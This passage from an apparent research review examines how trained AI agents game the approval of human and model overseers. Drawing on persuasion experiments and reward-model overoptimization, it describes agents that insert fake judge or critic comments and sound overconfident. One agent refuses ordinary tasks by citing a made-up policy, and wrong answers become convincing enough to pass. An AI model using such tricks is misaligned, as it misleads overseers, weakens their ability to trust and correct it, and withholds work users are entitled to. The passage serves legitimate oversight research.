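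### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

The experiment closest to judging an agent's action used questions with correct answers. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some took it alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who had instructions to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. The researchers paid quiz takers for correct answers and human persuaders when quiz takers chose the assigned answer. They warned quiz takers that the persuader's input might not be helpful and didn't allow them to search the web.

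If we treat choosing an answer as approving it, the results give a true positive rate and a false positive rate for each kind of persuader:

| Persuader | Right answer chosen when argued for | Wrong answer chosen when argued for | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (quiz taken alone) | 70.2% | 29.8% | 40.4 points |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 37.6% | 40.4 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 44.9% | 37.5 points |

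Human persuaders and Claude both raised approval of right answers and of wrong ones. The difference in approval between right and wrong answers stayed the same with human persuaders and shrank slightly with Claude. The paper also measures how often people went along with the persuader. They did so more often for right answers than for wrong ones, but the difference was again smaller for Claude (43 points) than for human persuaders (50 points).

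Claude's arguments acted mostly as persuasion. An explanation should help right answers more than wrong ones, but Claude's arguments helped both almost equally. They multiplied the odds of people choosing the answer Claude argued for by 1.99 when it was right and by 1.92 when it was wrong.

We can work out what would happen if more capable agents kept multiplying the odds of approval equally for good and bad actions. The next table starts from an overseer who approves 80% of good actions and 20% of bad ones:

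| Odds of approval multiplied by | Good actions approved | Bad actions approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| 2 | 89% | 33% | 56 points |
| 4 | 94% | 50% | 44 points |
| 16 | 98% | 80% | 18 points |

Bad actions gain more approval because the approval rate for good ones soon nears 100%. Approval becomes less and less informative but never misleading, since good actions are always approved more often than bad ones. If the overseer gives graded scores instead of verdicts, an equal boost to every action's score leaves their ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. The overseer could then restore the old error rates by requiring a higher score for approval.

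Approval becomes harmful only if persuasion works sufficiently better for bad actions than for good ones. A follow-up by Liu and colleagues suggests that it can work somewhat better for bad ones. They replaced Claude with DeepSeek v3 and swapped some of the quiz questions for ones about personal finance and conspiracy theories. When DeepSeek argued for an answer, it multiplied the odds that people chose it by about 1.7 if the answer was right and 2.2 if it was wrong. The gap between how often people chose right and wrong answers fell from 50.6 points when they worked alone to 41.4 when DeepSeek argued for the answer.

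People partly learned to discount the models. At first, people complied with Claude about 13 points more often than with human persuaders, but Claude lost about one point with each question. The decline came mainly from questions on which it argued for the wrong answer. When quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, their later compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Human persuaders saw no such drop. In the terms of the Bayesian model, quiz takers were working out the sender's rule, which was easier because the rule stayed the same throughout the quiz. An agent in training could change its arguments as its overseers learned to discount them.

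Claude's advantage seems to have come partly from its confident style. It wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for people, and used more words such as "completely" and "totally". These absolute words account for an estimated 1.5 points of its lead of more than seven points in compliance. An agent can easily sound certain without being right, so any agent can exploit an overseer who rewards certainty.

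### When the overseer is a model

Another question is whether larger language models resist persuasion better when they are the overseers. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 14 judge models give scores from 0 to 5 to mathematical solutions with deliberate errors. The researchers then added sentences irrelevant to the mathematics, such as a claim that an expert had validated the solution or that the judge had approved of similar reasoning before.

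All 14 judges gave some of the wrong solutions higher scores when these persuasive sentences were present. The average score on a set of problems rose by up to 8%. Appeals to the judge's earlier assessments worked best, and combining two techniques raised scores by more than 10% in one case. Telling a judge to ignore persuasion helped only against some techniques. Asking it to reason step by step tended to make the problem worse, because the persuasive sentences appeared in its reasoning.

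Larger judges were not reliably harder to persuade. Persuasive sentences raised the average score more often with a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge than with an 8-billion-parameter one, and more often with GPT-4o than with the smaller GPT-4o mini. But these comparisons count any rise, however small, and the choice of judge affected scores far more than persuasion did. On one set of problems, GPT-3.5 gave the wrong solutions an average of 4.20 points, while GPT-4o gave the same solutions 2.92. The persuasive sentences never changed either judge's average by more than about 0.3 points. Hwang and colleagues tested only wrong solutions, so we don't know whether the sentences would have raised the scores of correct ones equally, leaving the ranking unchanged.

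Larger overseers resisted persuasion better in a test with real arguments. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) used language models as judges in legal cases. When only one side argued, as in single-step approval, larger models were far less persuadable than smaller ones. When two sides argued, the smallest models appeared hard to persuade, probably because they couldn't tell the arguments apart and decided more or less at random. A larger judge can compare a legal argument with its own analysis of the case. Hwang's added sentences contained nothing to analyze, which may be why a larger judge did no better in that test.

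Two studies varied the persuader as well. In *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, Roy (2025) had four Qwen models with 1.8 to 14 billion parameters argue with each other about propaganda claims while playing fictional characters. Making the persuader larger made little difference. The listener's size mattered more, but the 7-billion-parameter listener changed its answers most, the 1.8-billion one less, and the 14-billion one hardly at all. Roy suggests that a medium-sized model understands an argument well enough to be persuaded by it but lacks settled views.

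These results are hard to apply to an overseer's approval. The measure records how much a listener's answers changed after the argument, but not in which direction, so it would count a listener who moved away from the persuader's view as persuaded.

Cheng and You measured direction. Seven models argued for 475 claims on controversial topics, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave its opinion on a seven-point scale. The stronger persuaders did better, but a single message had little effect:

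| Persuader | Shift after one message | Shift after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |

The shifts produced by the weakest and strongest of these persuaders differed by 0.19 points after one message and by 0.85 after three rounds. Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar pattern in people, for whom conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message written by the same model. Under MONA, an agent gets one message per step and isn't rewarded for using it to set up the next. This should limit how much training can reinforce persuasion, provided the overseer doesn't hold a long conversation with the agent before giving a score.

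How far opinions moved depended more on the listener than on the persuader. One message from DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama by 0.23 points, a Qwen listener by 0.71 and a Mistral listener by 1.48, although the three listeners are almost the same size. If opinions simply tracked beliefs, a rational listener with accurate expectations would not move towards the persuader on average, so the Mistral model evidently doesn't correct for every message arguing for the same side.

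### From prompted arguments to trained ones

In most of these experiments, the model was instructed to persuade but not trained against its listener. Cheng and You come closer to training on approval. They used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to shift the opinions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which stayed unchanged.

Training raised the model's effect on that listener only from −0.01 to 0.03 points with one message, but from 0.21 to 0.38 over three rounds, close to the 0.44 that a model more than 20 times its size achieved without such training. Some of the skill also carried over to listeners that had played no part in the training. The trained model's single messages moved the Mistral listener by up to 1.45 points, compared with 1.21 before training and 1.48 for DeepSeek-R1.

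Neither this experiment nor the political ones shows how the training affected informative approval, because the claims were matters of opinion. Persuasion might be weaker for actions, because an overseer can often test a program or look up a fact, which the quiz takers couldn't do, and a developer can instruct overseers to distrust confident language. But it could also be stronger, because people have usually thought about immigration before they discuss it with a chatbot, while an overseer may have no opinion about an unfamiliar action. In models of Bayesian persuasion, messages have the most influence on undecided receivers, because a small change in belief can change their decision.

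Evidence from people suggests that more capable models are somewhat more persuasive, gaining a point or two for every tenfold increase in scale. Such slow growth would by itself give overseers plenty of warning, but post-training and choosing replies by their predicted effect on the listener produced larger gains. Training on approval does something very similar. In experiments, models trained on human feedback became better at misleading their evaluators, which suggests that such training already produces unintended persuasion.

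## Training agents against weaker and equal overseers

Most agents in the persuasion experiments had not trained against the overseer they were trying to persuade. To see what such training does, researchers have an agent answer a question once, let a judge score the answer, and reinforce answers that score well. They usually keep the judge frozen during training. They also hold back a set of correct answers to check whether the agent's answers improve as the judge's scores rise.

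Training an agent on one-step tasks against a frozen judge directly tests single-step approval gaming, even where the researchers don't describe it that way. There are no later rewards, so ordinary training and MONA are identical. The agent also can't set up a later action or alter the judge. If approval rises while answer quality doesn't, the agent must be exploiting the judge's mistakes within that single step.

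Under MONA, part of an overseer's job is to forecast how useful a step will be for the rest of the task. The test leaves this out, since its judges only decide whether a finished answer is good. The judges are also frozen, which makes them easier to game than a person who notices a trick and starts marking it down.

### A judge weaker than the agent

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) paired an agent in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with a smaller judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) The tasks were mathematics problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The judge solved 66.7% of the test problems when it tried them itself. The agent started slightly below that level and passed it after a little training, so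 the gap in accuracy was small and opened up during training.

For each problem, the agent reasoned in private and then wrote a solution. Its instructions were to convince a judge that might be less capable. The judge read the problem and solution without an answer key and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The agent's reward was the share of votes in its favor.

Approval rose throughout training, but accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When an automatic answer checker replaced the judge in a comparison run, accuracy levelled off at 77.3%, which suggests that the judge's mistakes caused the decline. By the covariance test, approval was informative at first and misleading later. A developer without the correct answers could not have told from the approval scores when to stop training.

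In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the agent to give wrong final answers. Early in training, the judge's approval was informative enough to teach the agent to ignore this instruction and solve the problems. Its accuracy peaked at about the same level as before.

The agent's main tactic was to add comments to its solution that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. It did this in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Since the judge never changed, the agent's solutions must have caused this.

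These tricks seem to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. The gap between rewards on training problems and rewards on new ones was smaller with the judge than with the answer checker, and this difference grew when the researchers used only a fifth of the training data. Their explanation is that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every problem, whereas a mathematical method may help with only a few. An agent could therefore learn to game approval on a few tasks and then do it on many others.

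Kenton and colleagues also tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which fell steadily. This correlation has the same sign as the difference between the true and false positive rates, so it seems to show directly whether approval is still informative. But it pools answers to different problems. The agent can't choose which problem it gets, so what matters in training is how the judge ranks different answers to the same problem. If $x$ is the problem, the pooled covariance has two parts:

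$$\mathrm{Cov}(A,V) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(A,V\mid x)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[A\mid x],\,\mathbb{E}[V\mid x]\big)$$

In the simple model of training, only the first part changes the agent's accuracy. The second part is positive whenever the judge approves more answers to problems the agent finds easy.

Suppose an agent gives 100 answers to easy problems, 90 of them right, and 100 answers to hard problems, 10 of them right. The judge approves 90% of the answers to easy problems, whether they are right or wrong. On hard problems it approves 40% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. Overall it approves 85% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones, so its verdicts seem informative. But training on them doesn't improve the agent's accuracy on easy problems and lowers it on hard ones. Tracking accuracy during training is therefore a safer test of the judge than any approval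 rate pooled across easy and hard problems.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The agent gamed this judge sooner, using the same kinds of tricks. This is consistent with a wider gap speeding up gaming, but the change also made the judge less accurate in absolute terms, so we can't tell whether the wider gap or the lower accuracy caused the earlier gaming.

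Two changes meant to make the judge's work easier did not help. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the agent gamed it faster. When the agent had to write its solution in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and fell faster. The judge still gave one score for the whole solution, so this doesn't test the recommendation in MONA to keep each step small. Training the agent in a debate, in which the same model also learned to criticize solutions, kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy to 74.7%.

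### A judge equal to the agent

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) used the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 as both agent and judge. The model answered grade-school math problems and then judged its own answers without an answer key. In each of two rounds, it wrote four answers to each of 128 problems, and Zhou trained it to favor the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou switched off the agent's step-by-step reasoning to keep its accuracy low, which left many wrong answers for the judge to catch.

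On 1,319 new problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938, averaged over three runs, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. The next table gives approximate counts per 1,000 answers for the most conservative run.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 209 | 202 |
| Right answers approved | 201 | 195 |
| Wrong answers approved | 515 | 723 |
| Share of approved answers that are right | 28% | 21% |

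The judge approved about 96% of right answers both times, but the share of wrong answers it approved rose from 65% to 91%. The difference between the two rates fell from 31 points to 6, so approval was almost no evidence that an answer was right.

The initial 31-point difference should have raised accuracy, at least for a while, but it didn't. One reason may be that the figure pools easy and hard problems. Another may be that no reward would have improved this agent's accuracy much. When Zhou replaced the judge's verdict with an exact check against the true answer, accuracy rose by only about three points. Zhou ran this control mainly to test whether the training method itself makes answers more convincing. It doesn't seem to, since the judge's overestimate of accuracy stayed about the same under the true-answer reward.

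Because the model was judging itself, it might simply have become more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou froze the original judge and showed it the agent's wrong answers from before and after the first round of training. This test used 128 problems and models of several sizes, with agent and judge always the same size:

| Parameters | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
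|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 65% | 89% | 30.5% | 29.9% |
| 8 billion | 44% | 93% | 32.0% | 33.1% |
| 14 billion | 60% | 89% | 42.2% | 39.1% |

So the wrong answers had become more convincing. The 8-billion-parameter judge started as the strictest and ended up accepting the most. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports the same pattern for agents trained against separate frozen judges. In Zhou's experiment, the newly accepted answers were shorter on average than the earlier ones and had no odd formatting. They looked like ordinary solutions, but the arithmetic was wrong.

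How far approval can run ahead of the truth depends on how often the agent is wrong. If $g$ is the agent's accuracy, then

$$\text{pass rate} - g = (1-g)\,\mathrm{FPR} - g\,(1-\mathrm{TPR}) \;\le\; 1-g$$

A judge can overestimate the accuracy of an agent that is right 20% of the time by up to 80 points, but the limit is 16 points for an agent that is right 84% of the time. When Zhou let the 4-billion-parameter agent reason before answering, it was right 84% of the time, and the judge overestimated its accuracy by 8.6 points after training. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers. The overestimate was small because the agent made few mistakes, and it could grow if the same agent were given harder problems.

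### Judges that took no part in training

The agent might have learned quirks peculiar to its own judge. Zhou tested this by showing the 4-billion-parameter agent's answers to other models, including two from other companies:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 48% | 57% |
| Google's Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 76% | 92% |
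| Qwen3 (14 billion) | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3 (4 billion), Llama and Gemma, all three agreeing | 44% | 55% |

Llama, Gemma and the larger Qwen model all accepted more of the agent's wrong answers after its training, even though it had never trained against them. It had evidently learned to exploit mistakes that many language models make when judging, so hiding the judge's identity would not have helped.

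Requiring several judges to agree didn't solve the problem either. When Zhou trained the agent on the joint verdict of all three judges, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%. The larger Qwen model, which wasn't used in the reward, accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%. Training against a panel seems to have selected for errors that were more widely convincing.

### Making the judge answer first

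A small change in procedure almost eliminated the false approvals. Zhou first told the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring and to reject the answer if unsure, but the judge still accepted 72% of the trained agent's wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the agent's, and the figure dropped to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the agent's answer throughout. Hiding the agent's answer until the judge had solved the problem worked about equally well, and the judge still accepted 97% of right answers.

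The same judge could solve 93% of these problems. It accepted wrong answers because it judged them on plausibility, not because the problems were too hard. When it commits to its own answer first, it accepts a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake, so its false positive rate can't exceed its own 7% error rate.

Zhou also used this procedure as the training reward. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so its approval still indicated a correct answer. Accuracy stayed about the same, as we might expect, since training with the true-answer reward raised it only slightly.

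The remedy works poorly when the agent is more capable than the judge, because a judge that approves only answers it has reached itself will reject correct solutions to problems it can't solve. Training could then teach the agent to agree with the judge on hard problems, but not to surpass it. The remedy also requires answers that the judge can compare exactly, so it doesn't work for essays or business plans.

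### Gaming without a capability gap

An agent can game an overseer's approval without being more capable than the overseer. Zhou's agent and judge were the same model, and the judge was, if anything, ahead. It could solve 93% of the problems when it had time to reason, while the agent, without step-by-step reasoning, solved about 20%. Approval still became almost useless within two rounds of training.

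An agent might need to be more capable than its overseer to fool it in a single attempt. But in training the agent makes many attempts, and any wrong answers the overseer approves are reinforced. As in the earlier example with Elo ratings, oversight could therefore fail even when the two are equally capable.

Selection alone can have a similar effect. Zhou had a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judge its own programs. With one attempt per problem, the model's approval exceeded the true success rate by 20 percentage points. When the model selected the program it rated highest from 16 attempts, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of selected programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

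Agents can game judges larger than themselves. Lyu and colleagues found that their agent, with 1.5 billion parameters, learned to exploit judges with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, but never a specialized judge with only half a billion. The researchers had planted the tricks beforehand.

An agent doesn't always learn to game an overseer that is as capable as itself. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 as both agent and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, with no gain in accuracy. In the other two, neither the pass rate nor the acceptance of wrong answers increased. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so a developer who saw no gaming in one run could not be sure of seeing none in the next.

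### Judges that reason before scoring

If judges fail because they don't use the abilities they have, letting them reason at length before scoring might help. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that reasoned first with judges that gave a score immediately. The agents had 4 to 8 billion parameters and the judges 1.7 to 14 billion. The tasks were general requests without an answer key, so the researchers treated scores from a much larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as the standard. They used these scores, which ranged from 0 to 9, both to train the smaller judges and to measure the agents' progress.

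Most agents trained against judges that scored immediately eventually earned top marks from them, while their scores from the larger model fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Penalizing agents for moving away from their original behavior did not prevent it either. If the larger model's scores are right, these judges' approval became misleading, as it had in Kenton's experiment.

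Agents trained against reasoning judges also kept improving when the larger model scored them. Their scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. From the scores alone, the judges' approval seems to have stayed informative under heavy training.

Liu and colleagues found that the Llama agent had stopped doing its tasks. In all of the roughly 100 answers they inspected, it refused a request by citing a policy it had made up, then added text endorsing the refusal. For instance, when asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, it replied that the rules forbade it to write essays. The larger model kept giving such answers high marks even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the trick.

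The trick also worked on a judge outside the experiment. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this agent's answers to those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The other two agents did worse.

An 8-billion-parameter agent had thus learned to get high scores from a 120-billion-parameter judge that it had never trained against. This seems to be partly because the smaller judges had learned to reason by imitating the larger model's written reasoning, and may have picked up its weaknesses along with its standards. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without examples of that reasoning, the agents gamed only their own judges, and the larger model gave them low scores.

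A judge's agreement with the larger model on ordinary answers did little to predict how agents trained against that judge would behave. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the larger model slightly less than a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored immediately (85.9 against 87.8, where 100 is perfect agreement), yet training against the two judges produced very different agents.

The reasoning judges' approval fails the test when we measure true value by reading the answers. A stronger judge's approval is a poor measure of true value if the agent's tricks work on that judge too. Kenton and Zhou avoided this problem by checking final answers against known solutions, which is possible in mathematics but not for most open-ended work.

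### People with limited time

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), ran an early experiment with human evaluators. They trained models with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, using automatic scores meant to imitate human judgement. People then had three minutes to check an answer or ten to check a program. Training raised their approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed correctness. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose in two versions of the question task (from 41.0% to 65.1% and from 46.7% to 70.2%), as did the share of wrong programs (from 29.6% to 47.9%). In one version, people's verdicts on the trained model's answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Models trained on true correctness did improve,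 and they misled people far less often when they were wrong.

By these figures, human approval became less informative, as the approval of Zhou's judge did. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar pattern. After training on feedback, a model earned the top rating on more than 80% of its responses, a 48% increase, but it also used misleading language more often. A response can contain misleading language and still be useful, so this result doesn't settle whether the ratings stopped being informative.

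In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the original experiment's code. The code gave the agent only the beginning of the text the questions were about, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer. It gave the reward model none of the text, so the reward model could score answers only on how convincing the argument sounded.

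When Chandna and colleagues restored the full text and used a newer Llama model as the agent, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the gaming disappeared. When they kept the newer model but left part of the text out again, the agent learned little and still didn't game the reward, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation for the original result. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not rerun the study with people.

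Wen and colleagues responded that real human evaluators have limited information too, since a person with three minutes can't read a long text. Their results may well apply to overseers who lack the evidence to tell a right answer from a wrong one. They are weaker evidence that ordinary training on human ratings teaches models to mislead people, because most developers would try to give both the agent and the reward model the information needed to answer correctly.

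## Whether the gap or the overseer's own accuracy matters more

Kenton's agent became slightly more capable than its judge and gamed it, while Zhou's agent gamed a judge that was, if anything, more capable than the agent. So an agent doesn't have to be more capable than its overseer to game it, but the capability gap could still determine how soon gaming starts and how far it goes. If it does, a developer can use a mediocre overseer as long as the agent is even weaker. If the overseer's own accuracy matters more, a mediocre overseer is risky even with a weak agent.

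### Three hypotheses and how to separate them

The agent hypothesis is that stronger agents game approval sooner, whoever the overseer is. The overseer hypothesis is that agents of any strength game less accurate overseers sooner. The gap hypothesis is that only the difference between the two matters. Let $t$ be the number of training steps before gaming takes hold, $A$ the agent's skill, and $J$ the overseer's skill at telling good answers from bad ones. A simple equation covers all three:

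$$\ln t = c + b_J\,J - b_A\,A$$

$b_J$ is zero under the agent hypothesis, $b_A$ is zero under the overseer hypothesis, and the two are equal and positive under the gap hypothesis.

An experiment that changes only the agent or only the overseer can't show whether the gap or the overseer's accuracy matters more, so Kenton's experiment with a weakened judge did not settle the question. *LM as RM*, a study of agents with 1.7 billion parameters, reports that training needed a reward model larger than the agent and attributes this to the gap between them, but a larger reward model is usually also more accurate. Strengthening only the agent doesn't separate the two explanations either, because it changes the agent's skill as well as the gap.

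A crossed design trains several agents against several judges. Suppose two agents have skills of 1 and 2 and two judges have skills of 2 and 3. The table shows how far each judge is ahead:

| | Judge with skill 2 | Judge with skill 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with skill 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Agent with skill 2 | 0 | 1 |

Pairing the weaker agent with the weaker judge gives the same gap as pairing the stronger agent with the stronger judge. The gap hypothesis predicts that gaming takes equally long in both pairs. The overseer hypothesis predicts that it takes longer in the stronger pair, and the agent hypothesis predicts that it takes longer in the weaker pair.

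### Twelve pairings of agent and judge

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang crossed two agents with eight judges. The agents were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of a set of grade-school math problems before training. The judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Each judge saw a problem and a worked solution but no answer key, and had to say immediately whether the final answer was right. The agent's reward was the judge's confidence that the answer was right. Wang trained the agents with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps of 64 answers each.

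To compare judges, Wang set each one's threshold for approval so that it approved 80% of right answers at the start, then tracked its false positive rate. The fooled share is

$$h = \frac{\mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_0}{1 - \mathrm{FPR}_0}$$

where $\mathrm{FPR}_0$ is the rate before training. If a judge approves 26% of wrong answers at first and 63% later, $h$ is 0.5, because the judge has lost half of its original ability to reject wrong answers. The table gives the results for all twelve pairings. The AUC is for that agent's answers before training, and the final fooled share is the average over steps 101 to 150.

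| Agent | Judge | AUC | Steps until $h$ reached 0.3 | Final fooled share | Agent's accuracy, before and after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo 2 1B | 0.76 | 13 | 0.99 | 33% → 2% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 14 | 0.98 | 33% → 9% |
| 0.5B | OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 17 | 0.85 | 33% → 21% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 17 | 0.82 | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 19 | 0.83 | 33% → 11% |
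| 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 23 | 0.67 | 33% → 30% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 49 | 0.37 | 33% → 33% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.68 | 17 | 0.97 | 61% → 43% |
| 1.5B | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.70 | 18 | 0.98 | 61% → 47% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.81 | 23 | 0.65 | 61% → 59% |
| 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.70 | 34 | 0.80 | 61% → 44% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.87 | 45 | 0.41 | 61% → 61% |

Before training any agent against the 3B Qwen judge, Wang chose two comparisons for which the hypotheses predict different results. Wang measured the gap as the log odds of the judge's AUC minus the log odds of the agent's accuracy. In the main comparison, the 3B judge was 2.40 ahead of the 0.5B agent, and the 7B judge was 1.49 ahead of the 1.5B agent. The gap hypothesis predicts that the 0.5B agent will take at least as long to fool its judge as the 1.5B agent. Instead, it fooled its judge 3.5 times as fast, with $h$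 reaching 0.5 after about 26 steps compared with 90.

That ratio is somewhat unreliable because the share of cases in which the 7B judge was fooled levelled off just below 0.5, so when a run crossed that threshold depended partly on chance. With a threshold of 0.3, the ratio was 2.6. In the other comparison, too, the judge facing the larger lead was fooled sooner, by a factor of 1.9.

These comparisons also count against the agent hypothesis, because the weaker agent was faster in both. Only the overseer hypothesis predicts the order correctly. Subtracting an agent's log odds from a judge's assumes that one unit means the same for both, which isn't guaranteed. But in the main comparison the 3B judge also had the larger lead in parameters, at 6.3 times the size of its agent, compared with 4.9 times for the other judge.

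Four judges evaluated both agents. The larger agent took longer to fool three of them and ended up fooling them less, but it was slightly faster at fooling the 7B judge. Both the agent hypothesis and the gap hypothesis predict that the larger agent will be faster against every judge.

A weaker agent may be faster because it makes more mistakes that the judge can wrongly reward. In the first few steps, the 3B judge would have approved about 13 wrong answers per step from the small agent and 11 from the large one. If this explains the difference, the larger agent was slower partly because the problems were easier for it, and harder problems could reverse the order.

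### How deep the gaming went

The final fooled share tended to be lower for more accurate judges. Its rank correlation with the judge's AUC was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Its correlation with the gap was −0.30, and the interval included zero. Within the Qwen2.5, Llama and OLMo families, the larger judge always ended up less fooled than the smaller one.

Across model families, a judge's size was a poor predictor of the outcome. The three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended at 0.37 (Qwen), 0.67 (Llama) and 0.85 (OLMo) against the same 0.5B agent. Ranking them by AUC gave the right order, but their AUCs were much closer together than their outcomes. AUC can also be misleading. Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.2 3B were almost equally accurate on the 1.5B agent's answers, yet the agent took 18 steps to reach the lower threshold with one and 34 with the other.

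Wang also used the earlier pairings to predict how deeply the 0.5B agent would fool three new judges. The predictions from AUC ranked all three correctly and were off by about 0.1 on average. Random guessing would rank three judges correctly one time in six, so this is only weak support.

### A judge that approved everything

The 0.5B agent paired with the 1.5B Qwen judge is a severe case. At the start, 33% of the agent's answers to new problems were right, and the judge accepted 68%. After 150 steps, only 9% were right, but the judge accepted practically every answer, so its approval no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. A developer who saw only the judge's verdicts would have thought the agent was close to perfect.

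As in Zhou's experiment, the answers that fooled the judges were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The 1.5B agent correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, then gave their sum as 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge, the most accurate of the eight, approved the solution with a score of 0.82.

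Training on the true answers raised the 1.5B agent's accuracy by 5.4 points (interval 1.3 to 9.6), whereas no judge clearly improved it, which suggests that the judges' rewards limited its progress. The 0.5B agent gained 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, so it may not have been able to learn much from any reward in 150 steps. But its accuracy under the true reward ended at 32%, close to where it began, so the judge does seem to have caused the fall to 9%.

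### What twelve pairings cannot settle

The evidence favors the hypothesis that the overseer's own accuracy matters more than the gap, but doesn't establish it. Wang compared how strongly AUC and the gap correlate with the speed and depth of gaming. The interval for the difference just reached zero for both outcomes, so Wang could not formally distinguish the correlations. One reason is that there were only two agents, so the gap is the judge's log odds minus one of two constants and mostly rises and falls with the judge's accuracy. The intervals are also too narrow because the pairings share models.

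The experiment provides the least evidence about judges much weaker than their agents, the case that matters most for superhuman AI. Only Qwen3 0.6B was smaller than its agent, and it solved 58.5% of the problems while the agent solved 61%. The agent fooled it about as fast as it fooled the 1.5B Qwen judge (18 steps versus 17), so the gap had no apparent effect. But both judges were close to the agent in problem-solving ability, and both ended up almost completely fooled, so the experiment could not show whether a larger gap lets the agent fool a judge more thoroughly.

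### Reward models and the size of the agent

Earlier research on reward models also found that the overseer mattered more than the agent. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences. They then optimized agents against the smaller models and measured true value with the large one.

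They found that true value rises and then falls as optimization continues. They measured optimization by $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the original agent. When the agent writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the best, the gain in true value is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and under reinforcement learning it is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

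In both formulas, $\alpha$ describes how much true value the agent gains early on, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. The researchers chose the first formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000.

To find where true value peaks, set the derivative to zero. When the reward model picks the best answer, this gives $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$, so

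$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

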